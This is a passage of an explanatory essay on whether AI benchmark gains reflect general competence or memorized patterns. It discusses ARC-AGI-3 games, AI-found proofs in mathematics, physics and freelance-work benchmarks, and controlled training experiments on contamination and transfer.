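The most common problem, as in cd82, was that the model found out what a key did but not what it was for. Models also mistook new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Sokoban. In ls20, the player needs the right combination of keys, but GPT-5.5 played it as if it were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks. It took cd82 for a game about falling sand or flooding areas with color. The model guessed the rules of the whole game from how the screen looked, and wasted its moves acting on that guess.

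This looks a lot like a pattern store, and Chollet's imaginary program with a table of past situations would make the same mistake. People also compare new games with old ones, but they usually drop the comparison after a few moves that don't fit.

Winning a level was also poor evidence that a model had worked out its rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions under the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character, because that level could be won without the correct rule. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them. The model never recovered from its mistake and scored 2.04% on the game.

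The harness may have caused some of these failures by discarding the models' reasoning after every move. That could well explain why GPT-5.5 kept switching its guess about the game, from Tetris to Frogger to Pong. It is a less likely explanation for Opus 4.7's mistakes, because its wrong theories persisted for dozens of moves. Rerunning both models with their earlier reasoning preserved would show how often they still mistake a new game for a familiar one.

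Newer models play differently. The foundation found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games as logical statements and invented a shorthand to keep track of the game and plan its moves. It used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. This is how a model that learns the rules should play, and it is stronger evidence of rule learning than the score alone.

### General competence or practice

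Changes to the set-up explain only part of the gains. Even with the standard harness, the score of OpenAI's best model rose by 55 points between July and September. GPT-6 Astra may be better at learning rules in general, or it may have had more practice with games like these. The foundation thinks models had similar practice with the grid puzzles, whether or not it was intended, and the format of the games had been public since the 2025 preview.

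In the foundation's list of results, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, Sonnet scored 83.9% and Inkling 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scored 72.44% and Inkling 2.55%. Inkling's skill at grid puzzles barely carried over to the games, as we would expect if it had mostly practiced on puzzles. But Sonnet may have practiced on games, and the two models may have been tested with different harnesses, which could explain some of the gap.

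Keeping games hidden is good protection against models recalling specific games. The semi-private games pass through companies' servers, so the foundation requires the companies not to keep the data, but it admits that some could still leak. The fully private games carry less risk. The winning competition entries can run without an internet connection, so Tufa Labs' score of 72.56% is very unlikely to come from leaked games.

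The foundation also checks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private games. If the semi-private games leaked, a model's advantage on the public ones should shrink. This works only if we know which set is harder. The foundation's April paper describes the public games as materially easier, but its ARC Prize testing policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private one, which fits the paper better, but one model can't settle the question. The builder of the third-placed milestone entry also found that tests on public games predicted hidden scores poorly.

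A system can practice on similar games even when the test games are secret. The hidden games have mechanics that the public ones lack, which makes imitation harder, but both sets share the same grid, a few controls and basic ideas about objects. A system that has learned enough such mechanics might recognize most of a hidden game and have little left to discover.

Still, memorized patterns alone don't explain the best results well. The player has to find out which mechanics a game uses, combine them, and work out the goal, all in about as few moves as a person. A system that does this on dozens of games it has never seen can discover rules, at least within this type of game. Frontier models could hardly do this in March with the standard harness. It is much less clear whether the ability extends to other settings. The foundation did not call GPT-6 Astra AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop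 wrote that evidence for that was lacking.

New kinds of games would help more than additional hidden games of the same kind. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Low scores on it will be ambiguous, because the tasks may be harder and because first scores can depend heavily on the harness, as they did with ARC-AGI-3. A clearer test would use games that people find about as hard as the current ones but that look and work differently, perhaps with text or sound instead of a grid. Evaluators would run models whose training ended before anybody published the new format, and let them keep their reasoning. If GPT-6.2 Astra still played about as well as people, practice on grid games would be a poor explanation of its 100% score. If it failed most of the new games while people did as well as before, practice would be the more likely explanation.

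## Unsolved problems and paid work as tests

A model can't recall a solution that nobody has found, so if it solves an open problem in mathematics, evaluators can rule out item recall without knowing anything about its training data. Each problem works as a test only once, because a model trained after the solution appears may have read it.

AI systems solved many open problems in 2026. One of the clearest cases is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture about how quickly any computer program can solve a certain logic puzzle.

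### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The puzzle, called 3-SAT, has $n$ variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every choice takes $2^n$ steps, which is over a billion for 30 variables. A better algorithm might lower the exponent to half of $n$, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a limit to such savings. Their hypothesis, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is that for some fixed fraction $c$, every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on the hardest puzzles.

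In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an algorithm that breaks this limit. Both have a running time of roughly

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

where the $O$ hides a constant factor. As $n$ grows, the exponent becomes an ever smaller share of $n$, so no fixed fraction can be the limit. Ignoring the constant and using logarithms to base 2, the share is 1 for $2^{16}$ variables, one-half for $2^{256}$ and one-sixteenth for $2^{65536}$.

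Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, using 14 million output tokens. Anthropic and OpenAI both also published proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Someone still has to confirm that the statement being proved means what it should, because the computer can't check that. Szeider did this for OpenAI's version in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found it correct, though for a slightly weaker bound.

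The training data probably favored the wrong answer, as with sums in base nine. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that hundreds and perhaps thousands of published results depend on the hypothesis. A system that looked for the most similar material it had read would have found mostly work that assumed the hypothesis was true.

Unpublished work is harder to exclude. A researcher might have discussed a promising idea with a chatbot, and the company might have trained on the conversation. An anonymous commenter on Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) called on OpenAI to explain how users' data might reach its models, but the comment predates the ETH proofs and isn't evidence about them. It seems unlikely that anyone had a full refutation of such a well-known hypothesis and kept it private, though a partial idea is more plausible.

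The new algorithms have no practical use. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) describes a method that works in levels. Each level squares the size of the graph that the algorithm handles and lowers the relative exponent by a constant factor. Squaring a number doubles its logarithm, so a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ per level would produce the square root in the formula. Because each level squares the size, the savings arrive only for extremely large problems. The paper estimates that no algorithm of this type beats the best older ones on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables. The discovery is evidence of skill at mathematical research, but it doesn't make any model better at solving logic puzzles.

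### Known techniques in new combinations

A model can solve an open problem without inventing a new technique. Anthropic's paper cites 92 works on subjects including tensors (tables of numbers with any number of dimensions), counting algorithms for tree-like graphs, and the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. Some of these works may be only background, since the list also includes papers on the consequences of the hypothesis. Still, the range of subjects suggests that Claude combined methods from several fields. According to the site that hosts the paper, people understand only some parts of it, so a firm judgment of its originality may take a while.

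Simpler proofs soon followed. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted theirs within days. According to Cook (2026), Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published *An elementary refutation of ETH* a month later, with an 18-page proof they call elementary and self-contained. They used ChatGPT extensively but credit the main ideas to themselves. If a short elementary proof exists, the refutation probably didn't need a large new theory. But experts didn't find such a proof in 27 years, and a simpler proof is much easier to find once somebody has shown the statement is true.

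The Riemann hypothesis is a similar case. A certain function determines how regularly prime numbers are spaced, and the hypothesis is that all of its zeros still in question lie on a single line. In October an OpenAI model proved that none of them lie in a quarter of the strip where they could have been. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that the model's proof contains a new sieve, a tool for sifting numbers, but that its paper presents the contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the full hypothesis. The October result was public by then, so the later proof could have built on it as well as on earlier human work.

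Combining known methods still takes more than a simple pattern store, because no stored case included a refutation of ETH. The solver also had to notice which methods were relevant. Most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed to do this without a hint, even with only three stories to choose from, and Claude had far more material to search.

A model could produce these proofs if it knew many mathematical techniques and was good at combining and checking them. That is at least rule mastery in mathematics, but the proofs don't show how well the same model does at anything else.

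### Success rates for open problems

Unreported failures can make a lucky result look real in many kinds of research, but this is much less of a problem with proofs, because nobody proves a hard theorem by guessing. Even if Claude failed at a thousand other problems, it did refute ETH. We would need to count the failures to know how often it succeeds, and Anthropic doesn't mention in its account of the discovery how many other problems the model tried.

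OpenAI has published such figures for another set of problems. It gave a model about 4,000 open problems and, on October 6, released 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. If the failed attempts took as long, OpenAI used about 51 hours of computing for each full solution, including the failures.

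A model with a 6% success rate will probably fail on the next problem, but the rate is not a sign of weak ability, since most mathematicians would be glad to solve one major open problem in a career. The rate also depends on who picks the problems. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, according to Leech and colleagues. Easier problems could explain much of the difference.

A program can sometimes refute a general claim by searching through examples until it finds a counterexample. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, so this kind of search can't account for most of the results.

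Mathematics may still be a special case because a computer can check the answers. Developers can train a model on huge numbers of problems and reward every correct proof, and the model can test its own attempts while it works. Both are harder with a legal argument or a logo. Skill gained this way might not carry over to work that needs human judgment.

### Unpublished physics problems

*TheoPhysEval* (2026) tests AI agents on unpublished calculations from current research in theoretical physics. The agents can use the tools they would have in real work, and a program grades their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical problem would take a leading expert up to about a day.

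Because the evaluators report every problem, the result is a real success rate. With 50 problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to nearly 100%. The designers also kept problems that agents could already solve. Many benchmark designers remove such problems, which makes a test harder but means its score no longer estimates how a model does on ordinary research calculations.

Recall of specific problems is unlikely to explain Astra's score, but the methods may have been familiar. The problems were well defined and somebody had already worked out the answers, so Astra didn't have to decide what was worth calculating or whether the question made sense. A program that checks only the final answer can also miss a faulty argument that happens to produce the correct one.

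Human answer keys can also be wrong. Evaluators first marked several of Astra's correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade leading physics benchmarks and found similar problems more widely, with broken evaluations and scores close to the maximum.

Another physics benchmark, *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested five models on 63 problems that require deriving a published result and 43 that require working out what follows when some condition of the theory itself changes. The table shows the range of scores across the models.

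| Type of problem | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Derive a published result | 49.2% | 68.3% |
| Work out the effects of a changed condition, closed book | 18.6% | 74.4% |

The model that scored 18.6% on changed conditions must have scored at least 49.2% on published results, a drop of at least 30 points. The model that scored 74.4% on changed conditions must have scored at least 6 points lower on published results. A 6-point gap means little because the two sets contain different problems, but if the changed conditions were simply harder, the best model should have dropped too. The weakest model therefore probably relied much more on derivations it had seen. With tools, four of the five models completed more of the changed problems, but they still made conceptual errors and left out parts of arguments. Checking only the final answers might have missed these flaws.

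### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests work that a computer can't easily grade. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients paid for and measures how often judges consider the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

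This is evidence against the idea that AI progress is confined to fields where work can be checked automatically. It isn't strong evidence of general competence, because freelance jobs often resemble earlier ones, and developers may have trained their models on similar work. A model that had only memorized patterns for common jobs would still be useful to clients, but it would fail on unusual ones.

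GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of the physics problems but did acceptable work on only about a fifth of the freelance projects. One possible reason is that a client may reject a whole project because of one bad part. Suppose a project has 20 parts, all of which must be right, and the agent has the same independent chance of success on each. An agent that gets 83% of the parts right would complete about 2.5% of the projects. At 92.5% it would complete 21%, and at 95.7% it would complete 41%. Real projects don't fit these assumptions exactly, but a modest weakness in each part can look like a lack of ability when the score counts only finished projects.

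The two scores also have different ceilings, because a calculation has a correct answer but judges can disagree about which of two designs is better. If judges always had to pick one, a second professional as good as the first would win only half the time, though allowing ties would raise that figure. Scoring a second professional on the same projects would show how far 41.3% is from ordinary human performance.

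### Uneven success at research work

OpenAI has found similar differences within its own research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), it estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

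These tasks come from people who need the work done, so nobody designed them to suit a test format. But researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. If they chose harder tasks as the agents improved, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the progress. They may also hand over only their simplest monitoring tasks but their most troublesome serving code, in which case the gap between 79% and 25% partly reflects their choices.

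Narrow skills could explain the gap, since the agents may have learned many routines for monitoring and few for serving code. But serving code may also be harder, because it has to be fast and reliable as well as correct. The time a task takes a person doesn't show which explanation is right. Watching a training run can take three hours mainly because the run is slow, while three hours of programming may involve dozens of difficult decisions.

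An agent's tools could affect its success rate as much as the difficulty of the task. An agent that can't run its code on the chips the finished product will use has no good way to tell whether the code is fast enough. A low success rate can have a simple cause in the harness, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Each explanation predicts something different if it is the only cause of the gap.

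| Cause of the gap | People given the same tasks | Agents with better tools for serving code | Agents monitoring an unusual kind of training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Also do worse on serving code | Still do badly | Small drop at most |
| Missing tools | Do about equally well on both, with proper tools | Large improvement | Small drop at most |
| Narrow skills | Do about equally well on both | Still do badly | Large drop |

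OpenAI's success rates alone fit all three rows. Checking the last column would take the least new equipment, because the company could hide an unfamiliar fault in an unusual training run and see whether an agent notices it. The company would also have to give the same run to engineers who hadn't seen that fault, because the fault might be hard for anyone to spot.

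## Training experiments with known training data

Evaluators who test a finished model usually have to guess what it was trained on. A correct answer could mean that the model memorized the question or just that the question is easy. Researchers who train models themselves know what the training data contains, and they can change one part of the training and measure the effect on the score. If two groups of models differ only in whether they were trained on certain questions, any difference in their scores beyond chance comes from that training.

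*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole et al., 2025) trained pairs of language models to study memorization. Both models in a pair trained on the same web text, but one also trained on test questions with their answers, inserted at random points. Each question appeared between 0 and 256 times, with the number chosen at random. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on three benchmarks. But on questions that were not inserted, the models trained with test questions did hardly any better than their counterparts, and they did worse on those from WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

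This is almost pure item recall, and changing the question format was enough to disrupt it. Some WinoGrande questions appeared in the training text in multiple-choice form. When the test presented them as fill-in-the-blank sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies in the training text rose.

Models don't always memorize text in their training data. Inserting the same number of copies of a text had less effect in 500 billion tokens of training data than in 100 billion. When the inserted text appeared only in the first quarter of training, small models had forgotten it by the end. So finding a benchmark in a model's training data doesn't show that the benchmark raised the model's score.

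### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this kind of comparison into a score for each training example. The counterfactual memorization of an example $x$ is

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[M(A(S), x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}[M(A(S), x)]$$

Here $S$ is a random part of the training data, $A(S)$ is the model trained on it, and $M$ is that model's accuracy on the example $x$. The score is the average accuracy of models that trained on $x$ minus the average accuracy of models that did not. If the averages are 90% and 30%, the score is 0.60. If they are 90% and 85%, the score is only 0.05, because most models get the example right without training on it.

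The score measures how much accuracy depends on seeing the example, not how often a model recalls it. The imaginary System C recalled 60% of the published answers, but its questions would have an average score of 0.15, because its accuracy was 90% with those answers and would have been 75% without them.

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three text collections. Each model trained on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and about 300 had not. The researchers could therefore use the same 400 models to score every document. The score was the average accuracy of the models that had trained on the document minus that of the models that had not, where accuracy was the share of tokens predicted correctly. A news report in capital letters scored 0.65, while an article about stock options, made from a template that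 many other articles shared, scored 0.04.

The low score for the template article points to a problem for benchmarks. Removing a question from the training data may make little difference if reworded copies remain, and the question will then score near zero even if the model recalls the answer from a copy. To measure item recall, researchers would have to remove all the copies together.

The larger problem is the cost of training so many models. These models had about 112 million parameters each, and some open models now have 1,000 times as many. No company is likely to train hundreds of versions of its largest model to find out what that model memorized.

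Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a method that needs only the finished model and a sample of its training text. It compares how likely the model is to produce a passage $s$ after the text that preceded it in training, $p$, with how likely it is to produce the passage after random text:

$$\frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)}$$

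A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because that name is common everywhere. The ratio is then low, so the method doesn't count the passage as memorized. In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, between 55% and 90% of the passages that a simpler test would label as memorized were merely common.

Tiwari and colleagues checked their ratio against counterfactual memorization for 50 passages by retraining a small model without each one. The correlation was 0.71, which is good enough for a rough ranking. They have not adapted the method to post-trained models, which include most of the models people use.

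A more basic problem for capability tests is that the ratio can separate memorized text from common text, but not a memorized answer from a calculated one. A model that can multiply is very likely to write "56" after "7 × 8 =" and unlikely to write it after random text, so the ratio is high even if the model calculated the answer.

### Memorizing puzzles while learning to solve them

Training on a set of problems can also teach a model how to solve others. An early demonstration used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that both of them are knights. If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, but then her statement would make Bob a knave. So Bob is a knave, which means Ann told the truth and is a knight.

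Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, trained two models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, on up to 1,000 of these puzzles at a time. They then altered a statement in each training puzzle so that it had a different answer but about the same difficulty. Their memorization score is

$$\frac{\text{puzzles solved} - \text{puzzles solved both before and after the change}}{\text{all puzzles}}$$

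On eight-person puzzles, the score reached about 0.5, so the models could solve roughly half of the training puzzles only in their original form. Careless mistakes also raise this score. A solver with an 80% chance of solving each puzzle would score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 without memorizing anything. But the models generally scored higher on training puzzles than on new ones, which carelessness doesn't explain.

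As the models memorized more, they also got better at new puzzles. The invented figures below show how both can happen at once.

| Stage of training | Solved, out of 100 | Still solved after the change | Memorization score | Share of solved puzzles that depended on the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 10 | 0.30 | 75% |
| Late | 95 | 50 | 0.45 | 47% |

Xie and colleagues found that Llama's score rose because the model solved more puzzles from memory, but the number it could solve in altered form rose faster. Training on puzzles with a given number of people also usually improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers of people.

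The best evidence of real learning comes from GPT-4o mini. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no worked solutions, it solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Guessing would almost never succeed, because there are 256 ways to label eight people.

Another experiment is harder to interpret. Llama improved even when every training answer had at least one wrong label, and Xie and colleagues suggest that it learned from the parts that were still right. But they had flipped a random number of labels in each answer, from one to all, so an average of three out of five labels were wrong in a five-person puzzle. Llama may have learned only how to lay out an answer. GPT-4o mini did not improve when all the training answers were wrong.

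Even after training, the models' accuracy was almost zero when the puzzle reversed the usual rule, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. The models had learned a method that worked on new puzzles of the same kind, but they still treated knights as truth-tellers.

Knights-and-knaves puzzles all follow the same rules, and the models trained on little else, with Llama making 50 passes through the training data. Wei and colleagues' test questions had much less in common and were scattered through billions of words of training text. Either difference could explain why training on the puzzles produced a general method, while training on the test questions produced mostly recall.

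### A trial of transfer between subjects

Researchers can test whether a model's new skill extends beyond its domain by running a trial like those used to study cognitive training in people. Suppose they train five copies of a model on chemistry problems and five on an equal amount of music theory. Before and after training, they test all ten copies on chemistry, on a related subject (physics), and on a distant one (contract law), with fresh questions each time. The effect of the chemistry training is the difference between the two groups' scores afterwards.

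The results might look like this.

| Test | Both groups before | Chemistry group after | Comparison group after | Effect of chemistry training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 50% | 74% | 54% | 20 points |
| Physics | 50% | 61% | 54% | 7 points |
| Contract law | 50% | 56% | 54% | 2 points |

The chemistry group gained 6 points in law, but training of any kind would have produced 4 of them. Only the other 2 points, a tenth of the group's 20-point gain in chemistry, carried over to law.

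Even the 2-point difference could be due to chance. Suppose a chemistry copy and a comparison copy answer the same 1,000 law questions. If the chemistry copy gets 70 right that the comparison copy gets wrong, and the comparison copy gets 50 right that the chemistry copy gets wrong, the difference is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold. Training also involves chance, as McCoy and colleagues showed with copies of BERT, so each group would need more than one copy.

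The test questions were new, so the chemistry gain can't have come from recalling them. The weak result in law suggests that the training added patterns or rules specific to chemistry and related subjects. It doesn't show how general the model's abilities were before the trial, since a very capable model might also gain little in law because it had nothing general left to learn from chemistry problems.

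### Why models need a comparison group

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one of four domains. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained. The logic problems were knights-and-knaves puzzles, and the last column covers 36 other types of puzzle.

| Trained on | Math | Science | Knights and knaves | Other puzzles |
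|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Knights and knaves | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Other puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Every kind of training raised the math score by at least 18 points, so the third row alone doesn't show that logic puzzles are excellent practice for math. Compared with the other three copies, the copy trained on math itself gained only about 5 points more. Yang and colleagues think the model had already read a lot of math and that reinforcement learning of any kind brought this ability out.

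The science results suggest that some of the gains came from the model giving usable answers more often. The science test has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%, but the model scored only about 10% before math training. It must often have failed to give a usable answer. After math training it scored 19.6%, still worse than guessing.

Knights and knaves puzzles are the clearest case of a narrow gain. The copy trained on them went from 21% to 98% on new knights and knaves puzzles but gained only 3.4 points on the other types of puzzle, about as much as the copy trained on math.

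Training can raise a model's score even when the rewards contain no information about which answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that in one experiment, rewarding answers at random raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

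Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute Qwen's gain to contamination. When they showed the model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen completed none of the more recently published problems. When they trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains.

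Contamination may not fully explain the gains. Wu and colleagues also found that the Qwen base models did much worse when the questions came in the company's chat format, so part of the gain only recovered performance lost to an unfamiliar format. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the cause open, partly because another study found gains from random rewards in other model families. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that random rewards can make an existing ability more usable if the prompt already brings out some useful behavior.

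All of these explanations involve something the model had before training began, so a copy trained with random rewards is a good comparison. For Qwen, using this comparison would reduce the apparent benefit of correct rewards from 29.1 points to 7.7.

### From math and code to law and medicine

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied whether gains from reinforcement learning carry over to domains outside the training. They first compared 18 released models with their earlier versions, before that training, on 16 benchmarks. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in other domains.

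These averages depend heavily on two models, which gained 30 and 25 points in their own domains. The average for the other 16 is slightly below zero. The models also differed in their starting points and training methods, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on math, one on code, and one on subjects that depend on knowledge, such as law, finance and medicine.

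The copy that trained on math also improved at code, but both it and the copy that trained on code got worse at the knowledge subjects. Among the released models, those that trained only on math improved at code, and those that trained only on code improved at math. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over between domains with similar, highly structured reasoning but not to domains with less structured reasoning. This conclusion is close to Thorndike and Woodworth's common-elements theory, with steps of reasoning as the elements.

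The copy trained on knowledge subjects got worse at them but better at math, which doesn't fit this explanation well. Hu and colleagues suggest that less structured reasoning includes the skills that math needs, but then the training should have helped with those subjects too. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that math scores may instead rise after almost any reinforcement learning.

The type of training also matters. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model only on math problems. Reinforcement learning improved it on a broad range of other tasks, including some that need little reasoning, while training on worked examples mostly helped with other reasoning tasks. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning on math damaged other skills less than training on worked examples did, but the gains outside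 math were limited.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the models' training data before these experiments started. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) removed this uncertainty by using artificial problems to control all of the training. Reinforcement learning transferred a skill to a new setting only if the earlier training had included at least a little data from that setting. If this also holds for larger models, a failure to transfer from math to law could be due to a lack of legal text in the earlier training as much as to the narrowness of the mathematical skill.

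### Office work and software engineering

A more surprising case of transfer comes from Surge AI, a company that makes training data. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks with documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None of the tasks involved software engineering. They first trained the model on 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and then rewarded it for each requirement it met.

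| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks with many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| BFCL-V4, correct use of software functions | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, programming | 20.5% | 26.3% |

The programming gain is unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of questions. Of the 731 tasks, the model solved 77 new ones but failed about 35 it had previously solved. The net gain of about 42 tasks is roughly four standard errors.

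Ritchie and colleagues explain the gain by four behaviors that both kinds of work require:

- choosing a sensible next goal
- keeping an accurate picture of the situation
- sticking to the original requirements
- checking the result

On one office task, for example, the untrained model swapped the numerator and denominator when calculating a conversion rate, and continued even after detecting that some rates were over 100%. On a programming task, it moved some functions but didn't look for other code that still called them at their old location. The trained model avoided both mistakes.

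These examples come only from tasks that the model failed before training and passed afterwards, so they would seem to support almost any explanation of the improvement. Figures from all 731 programming tasks are better evidence. The share of attempts in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average amount of code it added fell from 416 lines to 112. The model checked its work more often, but this doesn't show that checking caused the extra successes.

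The experiment had only one training run and no comparison group. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that the model might simply have become more persistent or better at using tools. It may also have picked up working habits from Kimi's examples, which practice on office tasks alone would not have taught it. Researchers could train a comparison copy on Kimi's attempts at short, simple tasks to see whether the long office tasks matter. They could also tell the original model to run tests and reread the requirements. If its score rose to about 26%, it already had the necessary skills and the training had mainly taught it to use them.

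In Barnett and Ceci's terms, this transfer is far in subject matter but near in the form of the work. Both kinds of task take dozens of steps with files and tools, and the model could already program. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) found similar transfer in a model trained to predict how a computer terminal responds to commands. Its score on terminal tasks rose by 14.2 points, and its scores on three other kinds of computer environment rose by 5.0 to 11.8. However, the gains in those three appeared within the first ten training steps, so quickly that adapting to the task could explain much of them.

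Hu and colleagues' results are compatible with this. Training on math can't teach a model the facts it needs for a medical exam, but it can give the model practice in checking its work, which can help with any long task in a field the model already knows. Better working habits are a form of general competence, though a limited one, because they add no knowledge.

### A chess model that can do nothing else

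Researchers can also use controlled training to build a model that can't have general competence and see how well it does on a benchmark. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a model, KinGPT, only on chess positions, each paired with its best move. KinGPT has 25 million parameters, compared with 3 billion for ChessGPT, a language model with extra training on chess games and websites.

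The test had 300 puzzles in which the player can force checkmate within one, two or three moves, for a total of 600 positions. Tang trained three versions of KinGPT.

| Model | Chess positions in training | Correct moves | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT, puzzles and engine games | 13.4 million | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| KinGPT, puzzles only | 13.3 million | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| KinGPT, engine games only | 54,681 | 2.2% | 28.3% |
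| ChessGPT-Base | Not comparable | 27.9% | 83.7% |

Tang kept the test positions out of the puzzle training data, so the best version did not get its score by recalling them. But it was trained on millions of similar puzzles, and it can't hold a conversation or explain its moves.

The version trained only on engine games failed, but the cause isn't clear. It had about 1/244 as many positions as the puzzle version, and they came from whole games, where forced checkmates are rare. It was trained on about 12 times as much text per position as the puzzle version, so it did not lack training on the positions it had. Training another copy on 54,681 puzzles would show whether the problem was too few positions or the wrong kind.

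A deliberately narrow baseline shows how high a model can score without any wider ability. ChessGPT's developers had cited its results on checkmate puzzles as evidence that it could understand and apply the rules of chess. KinGPT, a narrow baseline, scored 84.6% on these puzzles, so a score at or below that is not enough to support a claim about anything broader than chess puzzles. The tiny model trained from scratch for ARC-AGI-2 serves the same purpose for grid puzzles.

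Tang goes further and concludes that pattern matching largely explains the larger chess models' scores. The baseline can't show this, because two systems can solve the same puzzle in different ways. ChessGPT's lower score is also weak evidence, since a model that reasons badly about chess would also score below KinGPT.

KinGPT may do more than match patterns. It makes legal moves in 99.5% of new positions, so it may have learned the rules of chess, at least for positions like those in puzzles. Tang could test this using positions with randomly placed pieces, as Pleiss and colleagues did with general-purpose models.

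To compare KinGPT with a larger model, researchers would need to control the training of both. They could remove every puzzle that involves a certain tactic, such as attacking two pieces at once with a knight, from the training data, retrain both models, and test them on that tactic. If the larger model could still find these moves and KinGPT could not, the two models' equal scores on ordinary puzzles would have come from different abilities.

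## Looking inside the model for rules or shortcuts

KinGPT and a larger chess model might find the same move in different ways, and a test that records only the moves can't show the difference. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can study how it produces its answers, which is called mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field.

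A language model turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer uses the model's parameters to calculate new activations from the old ones, and the last layer produces a score for every possible next token. Researchers can read all the activations, but there are no labels showing what they represent. One way to interpret them is with a probe, a small program trained to predict something from the activations, such as the sum of two numbers in the prompt. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not be using it.

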